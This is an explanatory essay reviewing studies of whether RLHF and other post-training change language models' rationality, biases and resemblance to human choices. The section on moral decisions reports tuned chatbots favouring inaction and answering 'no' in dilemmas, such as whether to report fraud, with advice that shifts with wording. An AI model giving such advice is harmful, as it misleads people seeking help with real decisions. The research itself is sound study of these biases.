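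Some of these models could have learned the answers from the web. Zhou and colleagues changed the names and numbers in three well-known tests, including this one, and most of the eight models scored about the same as before, so they probably weren't recalling the answers word for word. But they may have seen so many bat-and-ball puzzles that they can solve any puzzle of that type, which is a useful skill but a narrower one than thinking carefully.

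### The same model before and after tuning

GPT-4's result on the puzzles would be much more informative if we also had its base model's score. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does compare the base model with the model after RLHF, but on the multiple-choice parts of a range of academic and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that RLHF does not substantially change what the base model can do.

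The RLHF model did better on some individual exams and worse on others. It scored 5 points higher on the LSAT, the American law school test, and 10 points higher on the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for graduate school. But it scored about 5 points lower on SAT mathematics and 7 points lower on SAT writing. Each of these differences is weak evidence on its own. The GRE section had 40 questions at the time, so a 10-point gain is four more right answers. Opposite changes on two tests of school mathematics are also about what one would expect from chance.

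The exam result and the puzzle results are compatible. A multiple-choice question shows the base model what kind of answer to give and includes the right one. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its way of collecting written answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. Tuning has the most room to help on those questions, by getting the model to work through a problem that hasn't been laid out for it. So the exams are good evidence that RLHF added little knowledge or ability to GPT-4, but weaker evidence about how well the model uses its ability in ordinary conversation.

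More recently, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reported results that agree with this for another kind of reinforcement learning. That training left scores on six general benchmarks roughly unchanged, while supervised tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points.

OpenAI's comparison also runs from the base model to the finished one, so it includes the effects of both instruction tuning and RLHF. A small experiment in *FLASK* (2023), a test that grades answers on separate skills, better separates the effect of RLHF. It compared Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot already instruction-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, with StableVicuna-13B, the same model after RLHF. RLHF improved the model's logical thinking but made most of its other skills worse. The researchers suspected that the RLHF data was of lower quality than the instruction-tuning data.

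This result favours RLHF, since logical thinking is the skill closest to rationality and it improved even though the data may have been poor. But the result comes from one pair of models at one size, and the second stage used new conversations as well as a new training method.

Zhou and colleagues also compare two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, on their benchmark, which covers psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, games and group decisions. They treat the newer model as an improved version of the older one, with RLHF as its main novelty. This could have been one of the more useful comparisons available, since the older model had already learned to follow instructions, but the paper only plots the two models' scores and draws no conclusion from them in the text.

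Even a large gap would be hard to interpret, because some of the benchmark's measures of rationality are odd. Part of the score comes from self-report questionnaires, which ask things like how much the respondent enjoys thinking. A model can score highly by describing itself as thoughtful, and a chatbot trained to please may well do so. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the score is the share of times the model betrays its partner, since betrayal is the game's only equilibrium. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by working together, the score rises with their earnings. If RLHF made a model more cooperative, its score would probably fall on the first game and rise on the second.

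Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may increase rationality, because three chatbots fine-tuned from Llama, Meta's open model, did better in the games than Llama 13B itself. However, their list of models gives the version of Llama as "chat", which Meta had already put through RLHF. If that listing is correct, the comparison included no untuned model. The result would then be weak evidence against RLHF at most, because the fine-tuned models differ from Meta's in many other ways.

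### CogBench and its labels

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), a broader study, is more favourable to RLHF. It tested 35 models on seven experiments from cognitive psychology. The models chose between slot machines, decided whether to wait for a larger payment, inflated imaginary balloons that might burst, and estimated which urn a ball had come from. From these choices the team calculated ten measures of behaviour, including how fast a model learns and how much weight it gives to new evidence. They scaled each measure so that random behaviour scores 0 and the average person scores 1.

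The result most relevant to rationality is about metacognition, the ability to judge one's own performance. The models chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one paying $60 on average and the other $40. Every 18 to 22 turns the machines swapped places, and the models had to notice. After each choice, they stated how confident they were that they had picked the better machine. The measure was

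score = 1 − (c − f)²

where c is 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, and f is the stated confidence, stretched so that a model's lowest confidence counts as 0 and its highest as 1. A model that chooses correctly at its highest confidence scores 1 on that turn, and one that chooses wrongly at its highest confidence scores 0.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then used a regression to predict this score from model features such as size and use of RLHF. The regression accounted for some models being fine-tuned versions of others. RLHF had a statistically significant positive effect, with a coefficient of 0.46 ± 0.15.

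One weakness of the metacognition score is that it depends on how well a model chooses as much as on how well it judges its choices. A model that reports its highest confidence on nearly every turn will score about 0.95 if it picks the better machine 95% of the time and about 0.5 if it guesses, although its confidence doesn't track its mistakes in either case. Coda-Forno and colleagues noticed that the models with good metacognition were the ones that did well at the task. The regression may therefore reflect RLHF models' better choices between slot machines rather than better metacognition.

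In the same study, RLHF models were on average 11.7% closer to human behaviour than the other models across the ten measures. This figure comes from comparing distances on the full set of measures. A two-dimensional map of the same data makes the RLHF models look about twice as close, but such maps are mainly for visualisation.

Both findings depend on which models count as having had RLHF. The appendix labels nine of the 35 as RLHF models and gives Claude 1 and Claude 2 a separate label for AI feedback. Two of the nine are versions of Vicuna, and their label seems to be a mistake. Vicuna's makers used only instruction tuning, which is why *FLASK* could use it as the "before" model in its test of RLHF. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so it may have picked up some habits that ChatGPT got from RLHF. But counting that as RLHF would make a large share of open chatbots RLHF models too.

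The list also marks GPT-4 as not tuned on conversations, although it was one of the models behind ChatGPT. This matters because Meta's Llama 2 chat models had both RLHF and conversational tuning, so a regression can separate the effects of the two only by using models that had one without the other. Of the 24 models without RLHF, 18 are Llama 2 or models built on it, while the RLHF group includes GPT-4, by far the largest of the 35. The adjustment for size relies on outside estimates for GPT-4 and other models whose makers had not disclosed their size. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge this and say that missing information could affect the precision of their results.

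Correcting the labels for two of the 35 models might change very little. I would still put more weight on the comparison between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, because they at least share a base model.

The two models did about equally well on all the tasks but differed sharply in patience, risk-taking and random exploration. In this pair, tuning seems to have changed how the model makes choices more than how well it performs.

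### Predicting what people will do

Comparing matched pairs, as Shapira and colleagues did, avoids the labelling problem. In their study, base models had a large lead in predicting people in every kind of multi-round game: 75 wins to 4 in bargaining, 32 to 4 in persuasion, 25 to 1 in negotiation and 81 to 13 in repeated matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The lead also grew with model size.

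In the persuasion game, a seller knows whether a product is good and sends the buyer a message about it, and the buyer decides whether to pay. The seller profits from every sale, so in theory the buyer should ignore the message in a single round. Over 20 rounds, however, the buyer can see how often the seller has been honest, and may come to trust the seller or punish dishonesty. A model has to use this history to predict the next decision.

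Changing the prompt did not remove the base models' lead. The standard prompt put the model in the participant's position and left it to complete the decision. The team also asked the model to predict what a human would do, and told it to be naive, expert, fair, selfish or emotional. Across all the versions they could test, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

The aligned models predicted human decisions better when there were no earlier rounds. Shapira and colleagues tested them on about 93,000 human decisions from 2,416 one-shot games, in which two players each choose once between two options. The aligned models won by 4.1 to 1 and led in all 12 types of game. They also led on simple lotteries, but by a smaller margin. In the long games, they predicted the first round better but lost this advantage as the players built up a history.

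The proposed explanation is that tuning pushes a model's predictions towards normative answers. In the one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome at which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. People's choices in these games also tend to follow the equilibrium (the correlation was 0.62), so a model that leans towards it will predict them fairly well. The same tendency makes a model's predictions less accurate when people are holding grudges.

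This is probably the most direct evidence that tuning moves models towards textbook answers, since it compares matched pairs against a theoretical standard. But Shapira and colleagues use "normative" in two senses. They expect preference tuning to favour what raters approve of, which they describe as cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, but they measure closeness to equilibrium. The two conflict in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because most people approve of cooperation and the equilibrium is for both players to betray. The results fit the equilibrium sense better, at least for one-shot games. It is less clear why raters' approval would produce that result, and game theory in textbooks or instruction data might explain it better.

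In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict a much wider range of human behaviour. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains almost 26 million responses from about 208,000 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each entry is a transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, everything the person saw and every response. The team measured the probability each model gave to the person's actual responses.

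Post-training made predictions worse in almost every direct comparison between base and post-trained models from three open families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. The table gives the average decline as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Comparison with the base model | Average loss in predicting people (d) |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.11 |
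| Reasoning models | 0.14 |
| Vision models | 0.07 |
| Qwen2, instruction-tuned | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 0.04 |
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.16 |

These effects are small but consistent, and in the Qwen family they have grown with each generation, while the base models have got better at predicting people. Alibaba's changes to post-training between Qwen2 and Qwen3.5 seem to have increased the distance from ordinary human behaviour. We can't tell from these rows which training step was responsible, because "instruction-tuned" here refers to finished assistants, which have often had preference tuning too.

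Tuned models name the most common human response less often than base models do, so tuning must change which response they rate most likely, as well as how confident they are. Greater confidence alone could worsen a model's score without changing its top choice. Suppose 70% of people choose option A. On the measure that Binz and colleagues use, where lower is better, a model that gives A a probability of 70% scores 0.61, and one that gives it 99% scores 1.39, although both rate A as the more likely choice.

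The loss was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models have learned people's shortcuts and biases, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This is plausible, and they cite earlier studies in which human-like biases faded in newer models, though other biases grow with tuning. It remains a hypothesis because they measured the models' distance from people, not from the correct answer. Many of the experiments also have little to do with rationality. In one, people press a key to show whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words.

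### Bad predictions and good decisions

If a model predicts that everyone will maximise their winnings, its predictions about people will be poor, but its own decisions may still be good. A model could also predict people badly without being any more rational than they are. In bargaining over $100, for example, it might give every offer from $1 to $99 a 50% chance of acceptance. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to check whether a model's errors tend towards the textbook-rational answer.

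In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict which of two gambles a person would choose in each of 9,831 problems. They compared the predictions with people's real choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble that pays more on average.

People's choices followed that rule only loosely, with a correlation of 0.48. When the models reasoned step by step, their predictions of people's choices followed it more closely, with correlations of 0.94 for GPT-4o, 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.57 for the smallest model, Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o also followed the rule closely (0.90) when asked to choose as a participant. When it predicted monkeys' choices instead of people's, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

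So at least some of the error in predicting people leans towards the norm. But step-by-step reasoning made a great difference. Without it, the models' correlations with the rule were between 0.18 and 0.41, lower than people's. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether when it answered without reasoning first, which is hard to call rational by any standard.

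This may also explain an apparent conflict with the lottery results of Shapira and colleagues, in which aligned models predicted people better. They read each model's answer from the next token, without letting it reason first. If models in that condition follow expected value less closely than people do, tuning them towards textbook answers would bring them closer to people. The models in Liu's study, when they reasoned first, already followed expected value much more closely than people do, so moving them further in that direction would make their predictions worse. Nobody has tested this directly on matched pairs.

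Liu and colleagues included no base models, so their study cannot show whether tuning caused the models to assume that people are rational. They mention that editing removes mistakes from books and articles, which could lead a model to overestimate people's rationality before any tuning. But people also tend to assume that someone they watch making choices is choosing rationally, and in a second experiment GPT-4o's guesses about people's preferences matched those of human observers almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97). Raters may therefore find an account that overstates human rationality convincing. If so, preference tuning would reward that account, even though the raters themselves don't behave that way.

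### Two opposite findings about human-likeness

*CogBench* found that RLHF makes models more like people, while the Psych-201 study found that post-training makes them less like people. Julian Coda-Forno, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival groups of researchers.

Whether a model becomes more or less human-like as it improves may depend largely on where it started, because improvement narrows the gap with people until the model overtakes them and then widens it. On the cognitive reflection puzzles, people got 38% right, text-davinci-003 5%, ChatGPT 59% and GPT-4 96%. Each model did better than the one before, but ChatGPT's score was closer to the human score than text-davinci-003's (21 points away rather than 33), while GPT-4's was the furthest, at 58 points.

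Most of the models in *CogBench* were open models from 2023, and the majority struggled with the changing slot machines that people handle reasonably well. Psych-201 later tested stronger models. Its Qwen results fit this account, because the loss was close to zero in Qwen2 and only became noticeable in newer generations. They do not prove it, since post-training methods changed over the same period.

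The two studies also measure human-likeness differently. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared models' summary measures with those of the average person. They measured risk-taking, for example, as the average number of times a model tries to inflate a balloon. If people average ten attempts, a model that makes exactly ten on every balloon matches them perfectly, even if people stop earlier after a balloon bursts and continue longer after a success. Binz and colleagues scored individual responses in order, so the same model would do badly on their test.

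The Psych-201 study is better evidence than the earlier study on whether post-training makes today's models more human-like. It compares models with their own base versions, covers far more behaviour and includes recent releases. The earlier study's 11.7% difference comes from a mixed group of models, some of them mislabelled, and a gap of that size could easily reflect which models were in each group.

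Post-training can also make a model more like people. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices from an earlier, smaller version of the dataset. It predicted people's choices better than its base model did, even on experiments not in its training data. The average gain was 0.28, about twice the loss from training reasoning models.

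## Choice biases that appear or grow after tuning

On some tests of consistent choice, tuned models do worse than base models. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared the two on three biases already found in people: the decoy effect, the certainty effect and belief bias. For each bias, they wrote a control set of questions and a treatment set that adds the feature known to trigger the bias in people.

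### Three biases and one score

In the decoy effect, adding an option that nobody should want changes which of the other options people choose. In one control question, a model chooses between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone with a rating of 60. Either choice is reasonable. The treatment adds a third phone that is worse than the $350 phone on both price and quality, such as a $400 phone with a rating of 50. Someone who preferred the $130 phone has no reason to change their mind, but people often switch to the $350 phone, which now looks like good value.

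In the test of the certainty effect, the control question offers a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The treatment question offers a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. People tend to choose the chance of $4,000 in the control question and the certain $3,000 in the treatment question.

Those two choices contradict each other, however cautious the person is. Let u be the value someone places on a sum of money, with u(0) = 0. Choosing the 20% chance of $4,000 means that

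0.20 · u(4,000) > 0.25 · u(3,000)

The treatment question is the control question with its probabilities multiplied by four. Multiplying both sides by four gives

0.80 · u(4,000) > u(3,000)

so the same person should also prefer the 80% chance of $4,000 to a certain $3,000. A cautious person can be consistent by choosing the $3,000 option both times. If u is the square root of the sum, for example, the $3,000 option is worth 13.7 against 12.6 in the control question and 54.8 against 50.6 in the treatment question.

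Belief bias is people's tendency to accept a logically invalid argument because they already believe its conclusion. An example is "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, therefore some diamonds are transparent." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if the only transparent gems were rubies. The control version has the same form but uses invented words, as in "All zint are thade, some thade are snaff things, therefore some zint are snaff things," so that knowledge of the world can't affect the answer.

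Itzhak and colleagues measured each bias with a bias score:

bias score = share of treatment answers that pick the target − share of control answers that pick the target

The target is the option that the bias should make more popular, such as the $350 phone or the $3,000 prize. If a model picks it in 90% of treatment questions and 70% of control questions, the score is 0.20. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's choices shifted in the same direction as people's. For belief bias, the team treated the correct verdict as the target and calculated separate scores for valid and invalid arguments.

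The score measures only a shift, so the cautious person who always takes the $3,000 option gets zero. This is fairer than a test that penalizes any choice with a lower average payout.

### Scores before and after tuning

The team tested three OpenAI models: DaVinci, the original GPT-3 base model; text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had instruction-tuned; and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained with RLHF. They also tested Mistral-7B and Google's open model T5, each with and without instruction tuning.

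| Bias score | DaVinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | T5 | Flan-T5 | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Decoy favouring the cheaper item | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
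| Decoy favouring the dearer item | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

The certainty effect and belief bias increased in all three families, although the increase in the certainty effect from T5 to Flan-T5 was not statistically significant. The certainty effect was largest in text-davinci-003, which chose the smaller prize 67 percentage points more often when that prize was certain.

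The decoy results are mixed. Decoys drew Flan-T5 towards cheaper items, but its score for more expensive items was negative. Mistral-Instruct showed roughly the opposite pattern. Flan-T5 already chose the more expensive item almost every time without a decoy, so its score for that item had no room to rise. When a more expensive decoy appeared, the model sometimes made a mistake people don't usually make and switched to the decoy itself, which was worse in every respect.

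DaVinci's scores were negative because it chose the last option on the list almost every time on the decoy questions. The team presented the options in every possible order, so the target came last in half of the control questions, which had two options, and in a third of the treatment questions, which had three. A model that always picks the last option would therefore score 1/3 − 1/2, or about −0.17, whatever the products were.

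The same habit would produce a score of exactly zero on the certainty effect, where both versions have two options. Itzhak and colleagues mention the habit only for the decoy questions, so it may not explain DaVinci's 0.00 on certainty. Still, a zero doesn't show that a model is rational, because a model that ignores the sums of money gets the same score as one that weighs them consistently.

The results on the logic questions support this suspicion. These questions have correct answers, so we can measure accuracy as well as belief bias, and both rose from DaVinci to text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. We would expect this if DaVinci was mostly guessing and the later models had begun to understand the arguments, including whether the conclusions were believable.

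A model can also have a larger bias despite a low score. The bigger of two Flan-T5 models accepted more of the believable but invalid arguments than the smaller one. It still scored lower for bias on invalid arguments because it also accepted many more that were made from invented words.

GPT-4 showed some of these biases less strongly than text-davinci-003, but not all of them. Because GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose, the team added one example to both models' prompts. GPT-4 then scored lower for the certainty effect (0.20 against 0.43) and slightly lower for belief bias (0.15 against 0.20 on valid arguments and 0.41 against 0.47 on invalid ones). But when decoys favoured the more expensive item, GPT-4 scored 0.38 and text-davinci-003 scored zero. OpenAI has never released GPT-4's base model, so nobody can say which of these biases tuning added.

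### How much of the increase belongs to RLHF

The certainty scores of 0.00, 0.24 and 0.67 don't isolate the effect of adding instruction tuning and then RLHF to one model, because the three models don't share a base. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a newer base model trained on program code as well as ordinary text. The rise from 0.00 to 0.24 could therefore come from the new base, the instruction tuning or both. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that these two models may differ by more than tuning.

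The rise from 0.24 to 0.67 is better evidence about RLHF, because OpenAI developed text-davinci-003 from text-davinci-002. But the company did not publish enough about the change to rule out other causes, such as new instruction data. The increase was much smaller for belief bias (0.02 on valid arguments and 0.10 on invalid ones), so if RLHF was responsible, it affected one bias far more than the other.

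The two models in each T5 and Mistral pair share a base, but the tuned versions had only instruction tuning, so the comparisons provide no evidence about RLHF. They show that biases can grow without any human ranking of answers.

Another difficulty is that the team read answers from base and tuned models differently. For tuned models, they recorded the choice the model wrote. Base models often replied with more questions, so the team calculated the probability of each possible answer and took the most likely one. To correct for a base model's bias toward certain words, they compared each answer's probability after the full question with its probability after the word "Answer:" alone.

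In a small check, the team also used this probability method on tuned models and got similar results, so the tuned models' high scores are probably not caused by the choice of method. One result suggests that the base models' low scores might be higher with a different method. When the team gave the Mistral base model a few examples of unrelated choices, such as between a white shirt and a black one, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral-Instruct's 0.29 without examples.

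In that case, the base model seems to have had the bias already and to have lacked only a cue that the task was to choose. The other base models still scored low when given examples, so this can't be the whole explanation. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* also reports preliminary evidence of a choice bias in models without fine-tuning or human feedback. The bias is a preference for options that did well compared with their alternatives, sometimes over options that pay more in absolute terms.

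### The base model's share

Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B for their 2025 experiment with swapped instruction data because tuning had moved some of the models' biases in opposite directions. In the released versions, OLMo's certainty score fell from 0.00 to −0.13 after instruction tuning, while T5's rose from 0.09 to 0.17. On valid arguments, OLMo's belief bias fell from 0.04 to −0.32, and T5's rose from −0.03 to 0.50. On invalid arguments, belief bias rose sharply in both models.

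If the instruction data caused these differences, swapping the datasets between the base models should also have swapped their biases. The datasets were Flan, which contains more than 1,000 language tasks rewritten as single questions and answers, and Tulu-2, which consists mostly of conversations with an assistant. The team tuned each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, producing 12 tuned models.

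They tested these on the certainty effect, belief bias and 30 more biases from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025). The tests from that paper cast the model as a manager. For anchoring, for instance, the control question asks what share of a company's equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The treatment question first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%, which tends to pull people's answers upwards.

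On valid arguments, all six OLMo models had negative belief bias scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever data they were trained on. The certainty effect was far less stable. Three OLMo models that differed only in their random seed scored −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16. Their scores on a general knowledge test were almost identical, so the seed affected the bias much more than it affected what the models knew.

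Such swings make small differences between single models hard to interpret. A change of seed could easily produce the rise from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5. It would be more surprising if seed alone produced a rise as large as the one from 0.24 to 0.67 in OpenAI's models, but nobody outside the company can repeat that training with other seeds.

Across all 32 biases, the base model mattered modestly more than the instruction data. On average, two models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than two with different bases, while models with the same instruction data were about 4% closer than those with different data. The base model also mattered more in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other groups, so the result is less likely to depend on the team's own training shortcuts.

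Two of those shortcuts were training a limited set of added weights instead of the whole model and cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The shortcuts preserved the direction of some biases better than their size. On valid arguments, the released Flan-T5 had a belief bias of 0.50, while the team's own versions scored about 0.10. Full training on all the data might therefore move a model further from its base than these experiments suggest.

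The 2025 results are consistent with the earlier finding that biases grow with tuning. Pretraining can determine the direction of a model's bias, and instruction tuning can then get the model to answer in a way that reveals it. But both studies leave RLHF largely untested. Because the 2025 experiments stopped at instruction tuning, they can't show whether human rankings would have strengthened the base model's biases or replaced them with the raters' own.

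### Doing nothing and saying no

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that tuned models show a stronger omission bias than people do in moral dilemmas. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, even when acting would do more good.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports on four experiments. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct faced the same 22 dilemmas as 285 people from a representative American sample. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group. The models favoured inaction more than people did in the moral dilemmas and were more altruistic in the group problems.

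The team also found a bias towards answering "no", which people did not share. If an employee asks whether to report fraud, "no" means keeping quiet, but if the employee asks whether to keep quiet, "no" means reporting it. A model with only an omission bias would recommend silence under both wordings, whereas a model with only a bias towards "no" would reverse its advice. A model with both biases might recommend silence 80% of the time under the first wording and 50% under the second, so it would favour inaction overall but its advice would still depend on the wording.

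Both biases appeared again in a second experiment with reworded dilemmas and in a third with everyday conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the base model and Centaur, which was trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, had neither.

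This is better evidence than the comparison of OpenAI's models because all three versions have the same base. Centaur's result also shows that further training need not produce these biases. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from aligning the model with what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour. That is plausible, since a rater may well see caution as responsible and an instruction to break a rule as dangerous.

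The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because it tested the chatbot only after all its post-training. Meta had trained it on example answers and then used DPO on human preferences, so either step could be responsible. Meta did not use RLHF with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. The experiment also compared only one pair of models. In an earlier version of the research, Cheung and colleagues noted that GPT-4o did not share the bias towards "no", although it is also a chatbot tuned on human preferences.

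How a model's answer is collected also matters. Oh and Demberg (*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, 2025) found that relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgments. They argue that conclusions from earlier tests of this type don't hold up.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the possible causes of a "no" answer. A model may answer "no" because it judges the action wrong, or because it is biased toward the word "no", toward whichever answer comes second, or toward negative verdicts. Reversing the question can't distinguish between these causes, so Huang also varied the order of the answers and their labels, in 1.35 million trials of 20 dilemmas on ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families.

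The largest apparent yes-no biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. By contrast, several of the newest models seemed unbiased when the question was reversed, but only because different effects cancelled out. Asking models to reason changed the biases without removing them. Huang also let models answer in their own words and had a second model record each decision. When models from two different families recorded the decisions, they agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. The recorded decisions also broadly matched a separate measure of the models' moral views that used a graded scale instead of yes or no (median correlation 0.87).

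So the bias towards "no" may often be a habit of answering rather than a moral preference. Either way, a chatbot's advice is unreliable when someone asks it a yes-or-no question about reporting fraud. But the distinction matters for explaining the bias, because if tuning only taught Llama 3.1 to favour a word, the raters' moral views may not have contributed.

Omission bias also varies between tuned models. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, each answered two classic dilemmas 1,000 times. In the first, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o said to pull it 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. GPT-4o never recommended pushing him, and o1-mini did so 40.1% of the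 time. Because "yes" meant acting in both questions, o1-mini might just have been more inclined to say yes.

### Preferences and beliefs

A pattern across model generations has also led some economists to suspect that RLHF contributes to choice biases. Bini, Cong and colleagues (*Behavioral Economics of AI*, 2026) gave 12 models 16 questions from classic psychology experiments, 100 times each. Ten questions tested beliefs, such as whether someone neglects base rates, and had correct answers. The other six tested preferences, which they judged against expected utility.

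One preference question came in two parts. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both parts offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first part and gamble in the second.

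The table gives the results for the most capable model that the team tested from each company.

| Model | Preference questions answered mostly as people do (of 6) | Belief questions answered mostly rationally (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Older models showed the reverse pattern. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to only two belief questions. Within a generation, larger models were also more rational about beliefs than smaller ones, but less rational about preferences.

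The same split appeared in tasks closer to finance. Large models were fairly accurate at judging how long past movements in a series of numbers would persist when they forecast the next value, while smaller models, like people, overestimated how long they would last. Larger models also responded more to visually striking movements in a stock's price chart when choosing how much to invest, and such movements influence human investors too.

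Bini and colleagues conjecture that newer models became more human-like in their preferences partly because their makers relied more on RLHF. Their data can't test this, because every model in the study had been through some form of RLHF, leaving no base models for comparison. The generations also differed in other ways. For example, Meta trained Llama 3 on about eight times as much text as Llama 2.

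The effect of size is awkward for the conjecture. The large and small versions of Llama 3 had similar designs and the same training data, and there is no obvious reason why the large one would have had more RLHF. If size alone makes preferences less rational, something else must be at work. (The fall in rational answers with size was statistically significant, but the rise in human-like ones was not.)

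Memorization could explain both results. The questions came word for word from famous experiments that textbooks and websites have discussed for decades. Those discussions give the correct answer to questions about base rates, but for choices between gambles they usually report what most people chose. A larger model that had memorized more of this material would be more rational about beliefs and more human-like in its preferences, even without feedback from raters.

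The result of one of the study's attempts to reduce the biases fits this explanation. Telling models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by about 4 percentage points. Adding a summary of people's typical errors, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the share by about 29 points on three questions about gambles. Bini and colleagues attribute the drop to too much information. But the summary may also have made the models more likely to give the answers people give.

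### Why puzzles and choices can move in opposite directions

GPT-4 almost never made the tempting error on the reflection puzzles, but adding a decoy, a useless third product, could still change which product it chose. These results are compatible because a puzzle about the price of a camera has one correct answer that a model can calculate, while no single choice of phone is wrong. The decoy error appears only when we compare the model's choices with and without the decoy.

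Raters normally see one prompt at a time, so they can catch a wrong price but not an inconsistent pair of choices. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer that recommends a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000, and 80% prefer an answer that recommends a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. Each recommendation looks sensible on its own, but the two are inconsistent.

A starting model that is evenly split on both questions has a bias score of zero. With β = 1 and η = 1, ideal RLHF would make this model match the raters. It would recommend the $3,000 option 30% of the time when that option was a gamble and 80% of the time when it was certain, for a bias score of 0.50. With η = 3, those shares would be about 7% and 98%, for a score of 0.91. RLHF could therefore create a certainty effect in a model that had none, and make it stronger than the raters' own, while improving the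 model's answers to puzzles that the same raters could check.

That calculation shows that RLHF could have this effect, but not that it caused the rise in text-davinci-003. Belief bias also needs a different explanation, because a rater who knows logic can tell from one prompt that an argument is invalid. GPT-4 judged 84% of the arguments in that test correctly, more than any earlier GPT model, but believability still influenced its verdicts.

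A lower bias score also doesn't guarantee better decisions, as DaVinci's habit of choosing the last phone shows. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) state the general point in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. A model that ignores prices can't be swayed by a decoy, but it would give poor advice on which phone to buy.

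## Risk attitudes and the consistency of preferences

As the urn example showed, a steady dislike of risk is a matter of taste and isn't irrational. Tastes become irrational when they contradict one another. Suppose an investor would pay a small fee to swap shares for bonds, another to swap bonds for gold, and a third to swap gold for shares. A broker could then run what economists call a money pump, leading the investor round this circle and collecting a fee at every step until the investor's money ran out.

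RLHF could therefore make a model more cautious or more daring, and it could also make the model's choices less consistent. Inconsistency is a fault whatever the user wanted, whereas a change in risk attitude is a fault only if the user wanted something else.

### Testing consistency without judging taste

Economists can test whether someone's preferences are consistent without knowing what those preferences are. The method, called revealed preference, starts from what people buy. If someone could have afforded basket B but bought basket A, they must like A at least as much as B. If B would have left them with money to spare, they must like A more, assuming they prefer more to less.

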